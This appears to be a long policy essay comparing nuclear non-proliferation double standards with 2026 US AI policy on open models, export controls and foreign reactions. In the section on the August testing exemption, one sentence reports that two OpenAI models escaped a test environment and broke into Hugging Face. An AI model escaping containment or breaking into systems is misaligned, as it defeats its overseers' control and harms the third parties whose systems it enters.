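In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (2016), Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University compared the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 with what other countries did about nuclear weapons, and found no evidence of a relationship. An earlier draft, which he submitted to the 2012 hearing, describes the tests in detail. He counted every American warhead, from six in 1945 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

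| What other countries did | Cases in the 2012 draft | Link to the size of the US arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons | Every non-nuclear country in each year, 1945–2000 | None in the main tests |
| Gave another country sensitive nuclear help | Pairs of possible suppliers and recipients, 1951–2000 | None in the main tests |
| Voted yes on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council | 375 votes by 75 countries on 25 resolutions, 1945–2010 | None |

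To study the spread of weapons, he used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a country takes a step in a given year if it has not already done so. He controlled for wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalry, protection by a nuclear-armed ally, type of government, economic openness and the calendar year. For countries that acquired the bomb, he also controlled for whether a more advanced state had helped them. Rivalry and industrial capacity strongly predicted proliferation.

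Kroenig found no statistically significant relationship between the size of the American arsenal and nuclear proliferation. The linkage hypothesis predicts a positive coefficient, meaning that more American warheads go with more proliferation. Kroenig's estimates were −0.060 for exploring nuclear weapons, −0.020 for pursuing them and −0.075 for acquiring them. All three are negative, but each is less than twice its standard error.

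Kroenig also tried other measures, such as yearly changes in the American arsenal and the combined arsenals of the five, and ran separate tests for different periods and for American allies. A few results were statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from the hypothesis. Countries outside American alliances were more likely to explore a weapon when the American arsenal was smaller, allies were more likely to do so in years when the United States was cutting its arsenal, and after 1968 suppliers were less likely to give sensitive help when the arsenal was larger. Kroenig sensibly did not make much of these results. With dozens of tests, one should expect some to be significant by chance.

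Three years before Kroenig's article, Knopf argued in a Belfer Center brief that warhead counts are the wrong measure, because non-nuclear-weapon states judge intentions by policies such as ratifying the test ban or carrying out the thirteen steps of 2000. A study that counts only warheads might therefore miss the link. For example, the United States has cut thousands of warheads without ratifying the ban, and such a study would record those years as steady progress.

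The objection that "signs of commitment" count and numbers don't is a good one, but it makes the linkage hypothesis harder to test. Supporters of linkage have to name the signs in advance, or they can explain every failure by saying that the commitment wasn't convincing enough. American ratification of the test ban would be a clear sign, but it has never happened, so nobody knows what it would achieve.

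Kroenig's design has other limits. Every country faces the same American arsenal in any one year, so 56 years of data contain at most 56 different arsenal sizes, however many countries he adds. The arsenal grew until 1967 and then mostly shrank, while decolonisation, the NPT and the end of the Cold War changed much else. These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the warheads.

Security Council votes are also a poor measure of the indirect link. Sponsors usually negotiate a resolution before calling a vote and may weaken it until it can pass. A government that negotiated weaker sanctions and then voted yes would look fully cooperative. The tests leave out decisions to accept stricter inspections or give up enrichment, the kinds of cooperation governments most often say they are withholding.

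Kroenig conceded in the draft that his measures might be too crude and that the link might appear in diplomacy instead. He doubted that an unfriendly reception for American diplomats matters much if the weapons don't spread. That is a fair point about speeches, but a government that refuses inspections makes a secret programme harder to find. So his study is fairly strong evidence against a direct link but much weaker evidence against an indirect one.

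### The Obama years

During President Obama's first term, both sides could see what followed a visible change in American policy. The 2005 review conference had failed under George W. Bush. In an April 2009 speech in Prague, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He also reduced the role of nuclear weapons in American policy and signed New START, and the 2010 conference succeeded.

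Sagan told the House Armed Services Committee that the policy change had helped. He relied largely on an analysis of the speeches by Harald Müller, a scholar who served on the German delegation. Almost every government surveyed praised New START, and a third of the members praised the new nuclear policy. Only Iran and Cuba criticised Obama's initiatives.

Praise is easy to give, so it is weaker evidence of cooperation than what Egypt and Brazil did. In the third week, Iran tried to keep the conference's committees working on texts they could not agree on, which would have threatened the final declaration. Egypt's delegation leader stopped this at a heated meeting of the non-aligned states. Egypt and Brazil then apparently worked together to press Tehran to accept the final document.

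Sagan acknowledges that Egypt cooperated in return for American support for a 2012 conference on a Middle East zone. He thinks that states such as Brazil and South Africa would still have refused the document's nonproliferation parts without the change in American policy. Those parts were mild, however, and only encouraged members to accept stricter inspections.

Indonesia is a clearer example. Its foreign minister told the 2010 conference that Indonesia would begin ratifying the test ban treaty, and named New START and the new American policy among the encouraging signs. Parliament approved ratification in December 2011. Indonesia cooperated more after the nuclear powers did more, and its government publicly gave that as a reason. But Indonesia gave up very little, because the NPT already barred it from making any nuclear explosive.

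Rademaker saw no evidence from the same three and a half years that the theory had worked. He said he could point to many cases in which Washington was getting less cooperation than before. Sagan himself was disappointed that China, Russia and some non-aligned states would not support deeper sanctions on Iran. The two accounts are compatible, because better American behaviour seems to have made other states more willing to cooperate in easy ways without doing much to win their cooperation on difficult measures.

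The IAEA board's decision in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council is evidence that the double-standard charge does not have a large effect. New START had lapsed and the NPT review conference had collapsed, yet Niger was the only non-nuclear-weapon state to vote against the referral. Resentment may explain some of the abstentions, but it did not stop the majority from enforcing the rules.

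### Brazil, Egypt and stricter inspections

The Additional Protocol is probably the best place to look for cooperation that states have withheld. This voluntary agreement gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, sometimes at short notice, so they can look for undeclared activities. Most NPT members have accepted it, but Brazil and Egypt have not.

Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy declared that the country would accept no additions to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. But Brazil also has other motives for refusing them. It enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and in 2004 it limited inspectors' view of its centrifuges, citing commercial secrets. It might resist wider access regardless of how many warheads the United States had dismantled.

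Brazil has also faced few consequences for refusing an Additional Protocol. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since the early 1990s. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology in 2011, it asked buyers to have an Additional Protocol but accepted a regional arrangement of this kind in the meantime. Sagan counts the new rules as a sign of growing cooperation by Brazil and South Africa, but the exception made cooperation easy, at least for Brazil.

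Egypt's complaint is mainly about Israel, and it has long refused to accept further obligations while Israel has nuclear weapons and stays outside the NPT. This double-standard charge differs from Brazil's, and American and Russian cuts would not answer it. It is also very hard to separate from Egypt's concern for its security. If Israel disarmed and joined the treaty, Egypt would be both safer and more fairly treated, so if it then signed the protocol, we could not tell which change it had been waiting for. Refusing the protocol is also one of Egypt's few bargaining chips.

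Brazil and Egypt, which have both refused the Additional Protocol, belong to the New Agenda Coalition, the group that demanded the thirteen steps. The other four members, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, have been just as critical of the nuclear powers, but all four have accepted the protocol. A shared grievance can't by itself explain this difference. Brazil's submarine programme and, in Egypt's case, Israel's arsenal explain the refusals much better. The grievance may still have contributed by making refusal respectable.

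The charge probably has a clearer effect on debates about making the protocol compulsory, since a state can accept stricter inspections for itself and still oppose imposing them on everyone. Scheinman reports that, after years of debate, there has been no progress on proposals to make the protocol the standard for inspections or nuclear trade, or on proposals to discourage abuse of the right to leave the treaty. Opponents say that non-nuclear-weapon states should not take on more obligations until they see a deeper commitment to disarmament. Scheinman, who is otherwise sceptical about linkage, accepts that this does real harm and thinks these states are withholding support as leverage.

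The leverage has not produced much disarmament, and it may be counterproductive. Sagan argued in his testimony that when non-nuclear-weapon states refuse stricter inspections, the nuclear powers become less willing to cut their arsenals because they fear that more states will soon acquire nuclear weapons. Each side then waits for the other. He proposed that non-nuclear-weapon states treat better inspections as part of their own duty under Article VI. A government that thinks it has already kept its side of the bargain is unlikely to be persuaded.

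### Limits on enrichment

Governments have resisted enrichment limits more widely because these would create another unequal rule. Most proposals would generally let countries that already enrich uranium continue, while discouraging new national plants and offering other countries fuel from an international bank or a jointly owned facility. Japan, for example, would keep its plants while a newcomer went without. Disarmament by the five nuclear powers would not remove that inequality.

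Distrust of the nuclear powers does contribute. Sagan reports that many governments remember the 1995 promise of a test ban, and hesitate to give up commercial or security interests in return for promises that the nuclear powers might break. Their hesitation is reasonable given the treaty's history.

Scheinman puts more weight on hedging, by which he means keeping an option open in case it is needed. Iran is the main reason to hedge in the Middle East. Successive American administrations failed to make nuclear trade with Saudi Arabia and Jordan conditional on a legal promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Scheinman doubts that Arab states or Turkey would accept technical inferiority if Iran moved ahead. They would be complaining about unequal treatment relative to Iran rather than the United States.

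Very few countries have built such plants. Scheinman attributes this to their cost, export controls, national preferences and the unwelcome attention they attract. So most governments that resist a formal limit have behaved roughly as the limit would require. The harm from their resistance is uncertain and would come mostly in the future, if one of them wanted a plant and no rule prohibited it.

### Have the two camps drifted apart?

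Commentators often warn that the treaty is unravelling because nuclear and non-nuclear states want increasingly different things. *Is the NPT unraveling?* (Barnum and Lo, 2020) tested this using governments' position statements at review conferences. It analysed them with Wordfish, a method political scientists often apply to party election manifestos.

Wordfish places speakers on a scale using only how often they use each word. It assumes that the count of word *j* in statement *i* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, whose average λ depends on four quantities:

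log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ

Here α allows for longer statements and ψ for words that everyone uses often. ω is the statement's position on the scale, and β measures how strongly a word separates one end of the scale from the other. A word such as "conference" would have a β near zero, while "safeguards" and "abolition" might have large values with opposite signs. The program estimates all four together without any labels for which words belong to which side, so the researchers have to decide afterwards what the scale means.

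Barnum and Lo interpret their scale as running from nonproliferation to disarmament. They found little evidence that the two groups were moving further apart on it, which casts doubt on an important premise the pessimists hold.

The finding concerns a trend, and two groups can disagree strongly for decades without the gap between them growing. The drafting disputes of the 1960s suggest that this gap was wide from the start. Word counts also miss much of the meaning, since a government that welcomes progress on disarmament may use much the same vocabulary as one that deplores its absence. The study also predates the failures of 2022 and 2026. Even so, the finding makes it harder to argue that anger over disarmament has been building steadily towards a collapse.

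### Why an unequal treaty has lasted

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation that depends very little on fairness. In a 2015 article, reviewed in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), they argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Working together let the two share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint, for example by letting its own allies arm while the other held its allies back.

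Two superpowers could not police the whole world, so the arrangement worked only if most countries complied voluntarily. The treaty's benefits helped persuade them, and so did the expectation that the superpowers would restrain neighbouring countries too, because a country loses much less by giving up the bomb if its rivals must do the same. This fits Harries's finding that the states that joined in the 1960s thought the treaty unjust but feared nuclear-armed neighbours more. A government in that position can sincerely object to the inequality for fifty years without seriously considering leaving.

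The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thinks that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany, and to the nuclear parity that pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. He also argues that when nonproliferation conflicted with broader strategy, both Washington and Moscow put strategy first. In Pakistan's case, for example, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to the country's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The treaty also survived this selective enforcement, which began early on.

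It is hard to establish whether the treaty itself restrained anyone, because countries chose whether to join, and many that joined may never have wanted a bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviews the problem. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this self-selection by matching members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for a non-member and 1.14 percent for a member.

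Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matching cannot be perfect, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. If the estimate is even roughly right, the treaty greatly reduced the number of countries seeking the bomb, despite its unequal terms and poor disarmament record. A fairer treaty might have been more effective, but there is none to compare it with.

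Knopf, who believes in a modest link, expects the treaty to last. He told Karnaukhova (2023), in *Historically when dealing with nonproliferation people are thinking primarily about states*, that nobody wants to end it, because that would be a disaster. He thinks the critics who want tougher enforcement and those who want faster disarmament are both minorities, and that most people in between value the treaty, but he was nervous about the strain on it. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the most important strain is between the great powers, which have already split over Iran.

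## What does the United States do with its own AI, and what does it ask of others?

The NPT sets out in one text what the nuclear powers kept and what other states gave up. American policy on AI is spread across a published plan, several export rules, a testing framework that the White House has kept secret, and a few understandings with China. Washington encourages American companies to publish AI models and restricts what foreigners may buy or use, but it has not asked any state to forgo frontier AI.

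### Support for open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, available in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company. It adds that academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also makes a strategic argument that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America needs leading ones "founded on American values".

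The practical measures were milder than that language. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models. Federal agencies were to make computing power easier to get for start-ups and academics, and to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI said little about open models. It grouped them with other models that needed tests before release if their training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to *The White House's plan for open models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects. A later report from a Commerce Department agency under Biden was far more positive about open models but had less power to set policy. So support for open weights in Washington is older than the Action Plan, though Trump made it a stated goal.

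The government began to produce open models itself on 7 August 2026, when the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to develop open-weight models for scientific research in fields such as fusion and materials science. It is making the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American company whose existing models have up to 400 billion parameters. The programme's website invites universities, laboratories and companies to contribute data, tests and expertise (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Because the models are intended for scientific work, the initiative is weak evidence that Washington is giving away frontier AI, but it does show that the government is willing to release open-weight models under its own name.

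The commitment is less visible in the national security technology strategy that the White House published the same month. The strategy lists 15 critical areas, with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights or open-source software development in its 24 pages. The strategy describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission may not mean much.

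### The August exemption

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary programme for testing advanced AI models before release. Officials presented the details to companies on 4 August but had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who heard about the briefings.

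According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Developers would submit these models for a 30-day review before release, with limits on who could use them in the meantime. The framework does not cover open models, and it includes a clause stating that nothing in it restricts them once released. Ramkumar adds in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that the government would judge capability by performance in cybersecurity and hacking. The programme is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky.

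Reports differ on whose open models are exempt from testing. Ramkumar, in The Wall Street Journal, referred to open models made by American companies, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave the same account in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). According to *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Bloomberg reported that officials had told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either.

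These reports are compatible, since a closed-source requirement would exclude every open model, whoever made it. Ramkumar also wrote that only makers of closed American models would submit anything, which would leave out Chinese labs even if their models were closed. A voluntary scheme could hardly have reached them, since it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying, "China doesn't care about that." Chinese open models are therefore almost certainly exempt from the tests, although only the unpublished text could settle it. They can still be subject to other American measures.

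A foreign government would have trouble calling this exemption a double standard, because it depends on how a developer releases a model, not where the developer is, and appears to cover American and Chinese open models alike. But Washington also evaluates Chinese models outside the framework. The Action Plan, as AGORA reprints it, told a Commerce Department centre to examine them for censorship, Communist Party talking points, and security flaws such as backdoors.

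The exemption is harder to defend as a safety measure. A company can patch or withdraw a closed model after discovering a problem, but not an open one, so testing before release matters more for open models. Officials did have some reasons to focus on closed ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the top American products. The most alarming recent incident had also involved closed models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

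The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models. According to Xinhua, an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities jumped.

### Restrictions on foreign buyers and users

Nationality matters much more in American export controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep an edge in AI, but allows sales of some weaker ones (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and that China had ordered few of them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

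Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exclusion if the exporter reports the sale.

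A Malaysian company that builds a data centre near Kuala Lumpur may therefore need a licence when an American company next door does not. Washington justifies the difference by the risk of smuggling. The rule describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and Tang reports suspicions that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. American officials can presumably investigate an American company more easily than a foreign one. That may justify the different treatment, but the rule still treats buyers differently by nationality as well as by conduct. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia have objected to unequal nuclear rules, so they already know the argument against unequal treatment.

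The Biden administration had tried to control exports of models as well as chips. In January 2025, just before leaving office, it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule also divided countries into three groups: close allies, which could buy chips fairly freely; a large middle group, which faced limits; and adversaries. It did not restrict published weights. An American developer might have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in India, but it could have posted the same weights online for everyone. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

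Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration's Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, including for Americans, until 1 July.

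Of these measures, the June order came closest to a rule that Americans may use frontier AI and foreigners may not. It made no exception for allies, so it treated a hospital in London the same as a laboratory in Shanghai. But it lasted less than three weeks, and the government did not ask foreign states to accept it as a principle.

The order could work only because both models were closed. The government can cut off a foreign user's access to Fable 5 overnight, but not to an American open model that the user has already downloaded.

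### Chinese open models after Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration then considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research.

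The accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually more advanced one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft. If officials can substantiate this, Chinese labs copied American systems cheaply and then competed with the originals. But many American developers also use distillation, and treating it as theft could restrict independently built open models.

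Officials have considered several other measures, some before Kimi K3 appeared. In 2025 the administration discussed an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios reports that the Commerce Department also weighed supply-chain restrictions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Two security offices considered an advisory to discourage Americans from using Chinese models. In early August the question was still far from resolved.

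Most of these options would limit what Americans can do with Chinese models rather than stop China from making them, but they could still support a charge of selective enforcement. If the United States promoted its own open models abroad and banned Chinese ones at home, it would have to show that the Chinese models were more dangerous or that their developers had broken a rule. Bessent answered that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. That would be fair, but Axios observed that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

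### Has Washington asked any state to forgo frontier AI?

The United States has not publicly asked any government to give up frontier AI, and it has not proposed a treaty that would require this. Its chip controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can train by withholding supplies. China has not promised to stop developing frontier models, and it is free to build them with its own chips if it can.

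In the plan that AGORA reprints, Washington urges its allies to adopt American export controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell to adversaries what American companies may not. If allies do backfill, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some foreign-made goods. It also warns against relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies for such controls. The United States and its allies together hold near-monopolies on many parts of chip manufacturing, so these controls depend on allied cooperation, unlike a ban on American sales.

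The plan also recommends that the United States export its full range of AI technology, including chips, models and standards, to every country willing to join its "AI alliance". The stated purpose is to keep those countries from depending on rivals. This is roughly the opposite of asking them to abstain from AI, though it would leave them dependent on American suppliers.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Before the Washington summit, their governments planned the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, covering the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions caused by competition over them (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)).

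In Washington, Xi sounded more willing to accept limits than Trump did. Trump posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026) reports that Xi also wanted Trump to loosen American export restrictions on advanced chips.

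The September summit produced a plan for a channel to handle AI-related incidents, but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Greer said afterwards that it had brought "no specific new AI developments". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, also reports that Trump named the Justice Department as the main safeguard for advanced AI. That safeguard relies on American law and includes no commitment that another country could match.

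Trump's position had shifted somewhat by 19 November, when he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne reports that he also said this had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to stay ahead. Both governments can keep this agreement and still build the most powerful models they can. The new rule on remote access to chips also took effect the day the leaders met.

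| What American officials have sought | From whom | Would the United States accept the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls that match American ones | Allies | Yes, for its own exporters |
| Use of American chips, models and standards | Countries that join its AI alliance | Not a limit |
| The same standards for Chinese and American models | Chinese developers | In principle, but detailed standards did not exist |
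| A channel for AI incidents | China | Yes |
| Human involvement in military decisions | China | Yes |

The United States has mostly been even-handed in what it asks of others, and it has imposed its unequal measures, such as the June order and the chip licences, without asking for agreement. In the nuclear case, by contrast, the five nuclear-weapon states needed other governments to sign an unequal promise. China can retaliate against American chip controls or look for ways around them, but nobody has proposed an unequal promise for it to sign or refuse. For now, a loss of legitimacy would probably most affect what the United States asks of its allies, because they can quietly enforce American controls less strictly.

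### The American dispute over open weights

The shock of Kimi K3 also started an argument among American companies. On 24 July a group of them published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", to discourage Washington from restricting open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure, and that open weights let a broad community find and fix problems. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation.

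Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought a ban on Chinese models would do little for security, because it would bind legitimate American businesses, and criminals and hostile governments are unlikely to be among them. But he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer. He wanted tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed (Axios).

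These positions closely match commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs from competition but denied that this was his aim. His testing proposal has an advantage over the August framework because it would apply one rule to every sufficiently capable model. But it would be difficult to enforce on a model that a Chinese lab had already put online.

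OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the industry letter after initially abstaining, but Axios has described it, along with Anthropic, as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI has its own open model and has warned against distillation, which the letter defends.

American officials are divided too. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, and has argued that more scrutiny of open models could help the largest companies shut out competitors. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said open models have a "tremendous role", according to The Standard. Bessent and Greer have focused on the threat from Chinese models. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Chan's description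 fits the August exemption but not the chip rules.

The chip rules have also divided departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips but later played them down. Many members of Congress want to go further than either department. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that one Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for chip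 sales to China.

The clearest American call for shared restraint came from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Willison reports that it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not ask other countries to stop while American companies continued, and building such tools would not by itself commit anyone to slow down. Two months later, Trump was still saying he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

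## Are other governments already accusing the United States of a double standard on AI?

China's government has accused the United States of a double standard on AI in those words. European and Indian leaders have complained more politely about unequal access. They object to losing access to closed models that Americans are allowed to use, and China also objects to chip controls and to American threats against its companies. Their main statements do not criticise Washington for encouraging open models.

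### Europe and the June order

On 12 June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The European Union was then preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. Two days later, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

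The Commission spoke of "partners" and did not say that every country should have access, so a rule that admitted Germans and excluded Kenyans would have met its request. Regnier challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Like India in 1998, Europe was complaining that it had been put in the wrong class of countries.

French President Emmanuel Macron was blunter at the G7 summit on 17 June. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, although he thought it good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models. He pleaded with Washington not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also said that democracies ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments.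 France therefore shares the main purpose of the American controls, as long as it has access to the models itself.

European governments responded by negotiating. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) predicted that they would avoid Trump's feud with Anthropic and lobby for trusted status. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. The order had cut off even ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, and by 25 June the Commission had held talks with the White House about restoring access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to bargain with the government that could switch off the model, not the company that made it.

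Politicians outside government were freer to express anger. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for European AI sovereignty. *Dependence Day?* (2026), from France's advisory AI and Digital Council, treats the order as another step towards normalising such cut-offs. These complaints are mostly about dependence rather than a double standard, since a European hospital that loses a model overnight has the same problem whether or not American hospitals lose it too, as they did in June.

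### India asks for access

Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke at the same G7 summit as a guest. In the text on his official website, PMIndia, he argues that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, so access to frontier models should be "broad and inclusive". He then says that democratic nations should have such models to protect their critical infrastructure. This second position covers fewer countries, since many of the developing countries India seeks to speak for are not democracies. Modi did not mention the United States or the order, so his remarks were closer to a request than an accusation.

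India's technology ministry was still making that request in July. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Washington let Indians use Fable 5 again on 1 July but kept Mythos 5 for the original members of Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access so they can look for weaknesses in their own software. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said India wanted to join but could not wait. His officials had started testing critical code with other models, which he thought were 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos.

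Indian businesses were also looking at Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run cheaply on their own machines. Experts told Gupta that companies that switch are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat testing, retraining and regulatory certification.

Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said India should not settle for access at Washington's discretion. He wanted India to be treated as allies are, or at least to have a published framework based on agreements such as Pax Silica, which India has joined. He objects partly to unfairness and partly to uncertainty. A published rule that ranked India below Britain would still be unequal, but an Indian bank could plan around it.

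### Two lessons from nuclear denial

The nuclear export controls that followed India's 1974 test give Indians an obvious precedent for the June order. Ten days after the order, Kapoor and Zutshi of India's Institute for Competitiveness recalled in the Economic Times that India had built its nuclear programme without being able to count on outside help. In their view, being denied that help changed how India built the programme but not the end result. They want India to prepare for being cut off again by creating the conditions for many competing AI laboratories, not just one or two national champions.

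They also warn against pushing the nuclear comparison too far, because a nuclear programme depends on physical facilities and reaches definite thresholds, while the AI frontier keeps moving. Although they compare the order to nuclear denial, they do not accuse Washington of a double standard. They think other countries should have seen the order coming, and call it "completely fair" that foreign customers come second in American political decisions.

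*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes (2026)*, an Indian study published four months before the June order, found that technology denial works only when several countries jointly control the supply chain, the target cannot adapt, and the target has no other partner to turn to. The order largely failed to meet the last condition, since Indian companies could download a Chinese model. The study concluded that countries such as India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by building up their own capabilities.

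Other Indian writers draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Sharma and Prasad's *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans* argues that India should choose collaboration over self-sufficiency, and use foreign partnerships to develop its foundational strengths while it still can.

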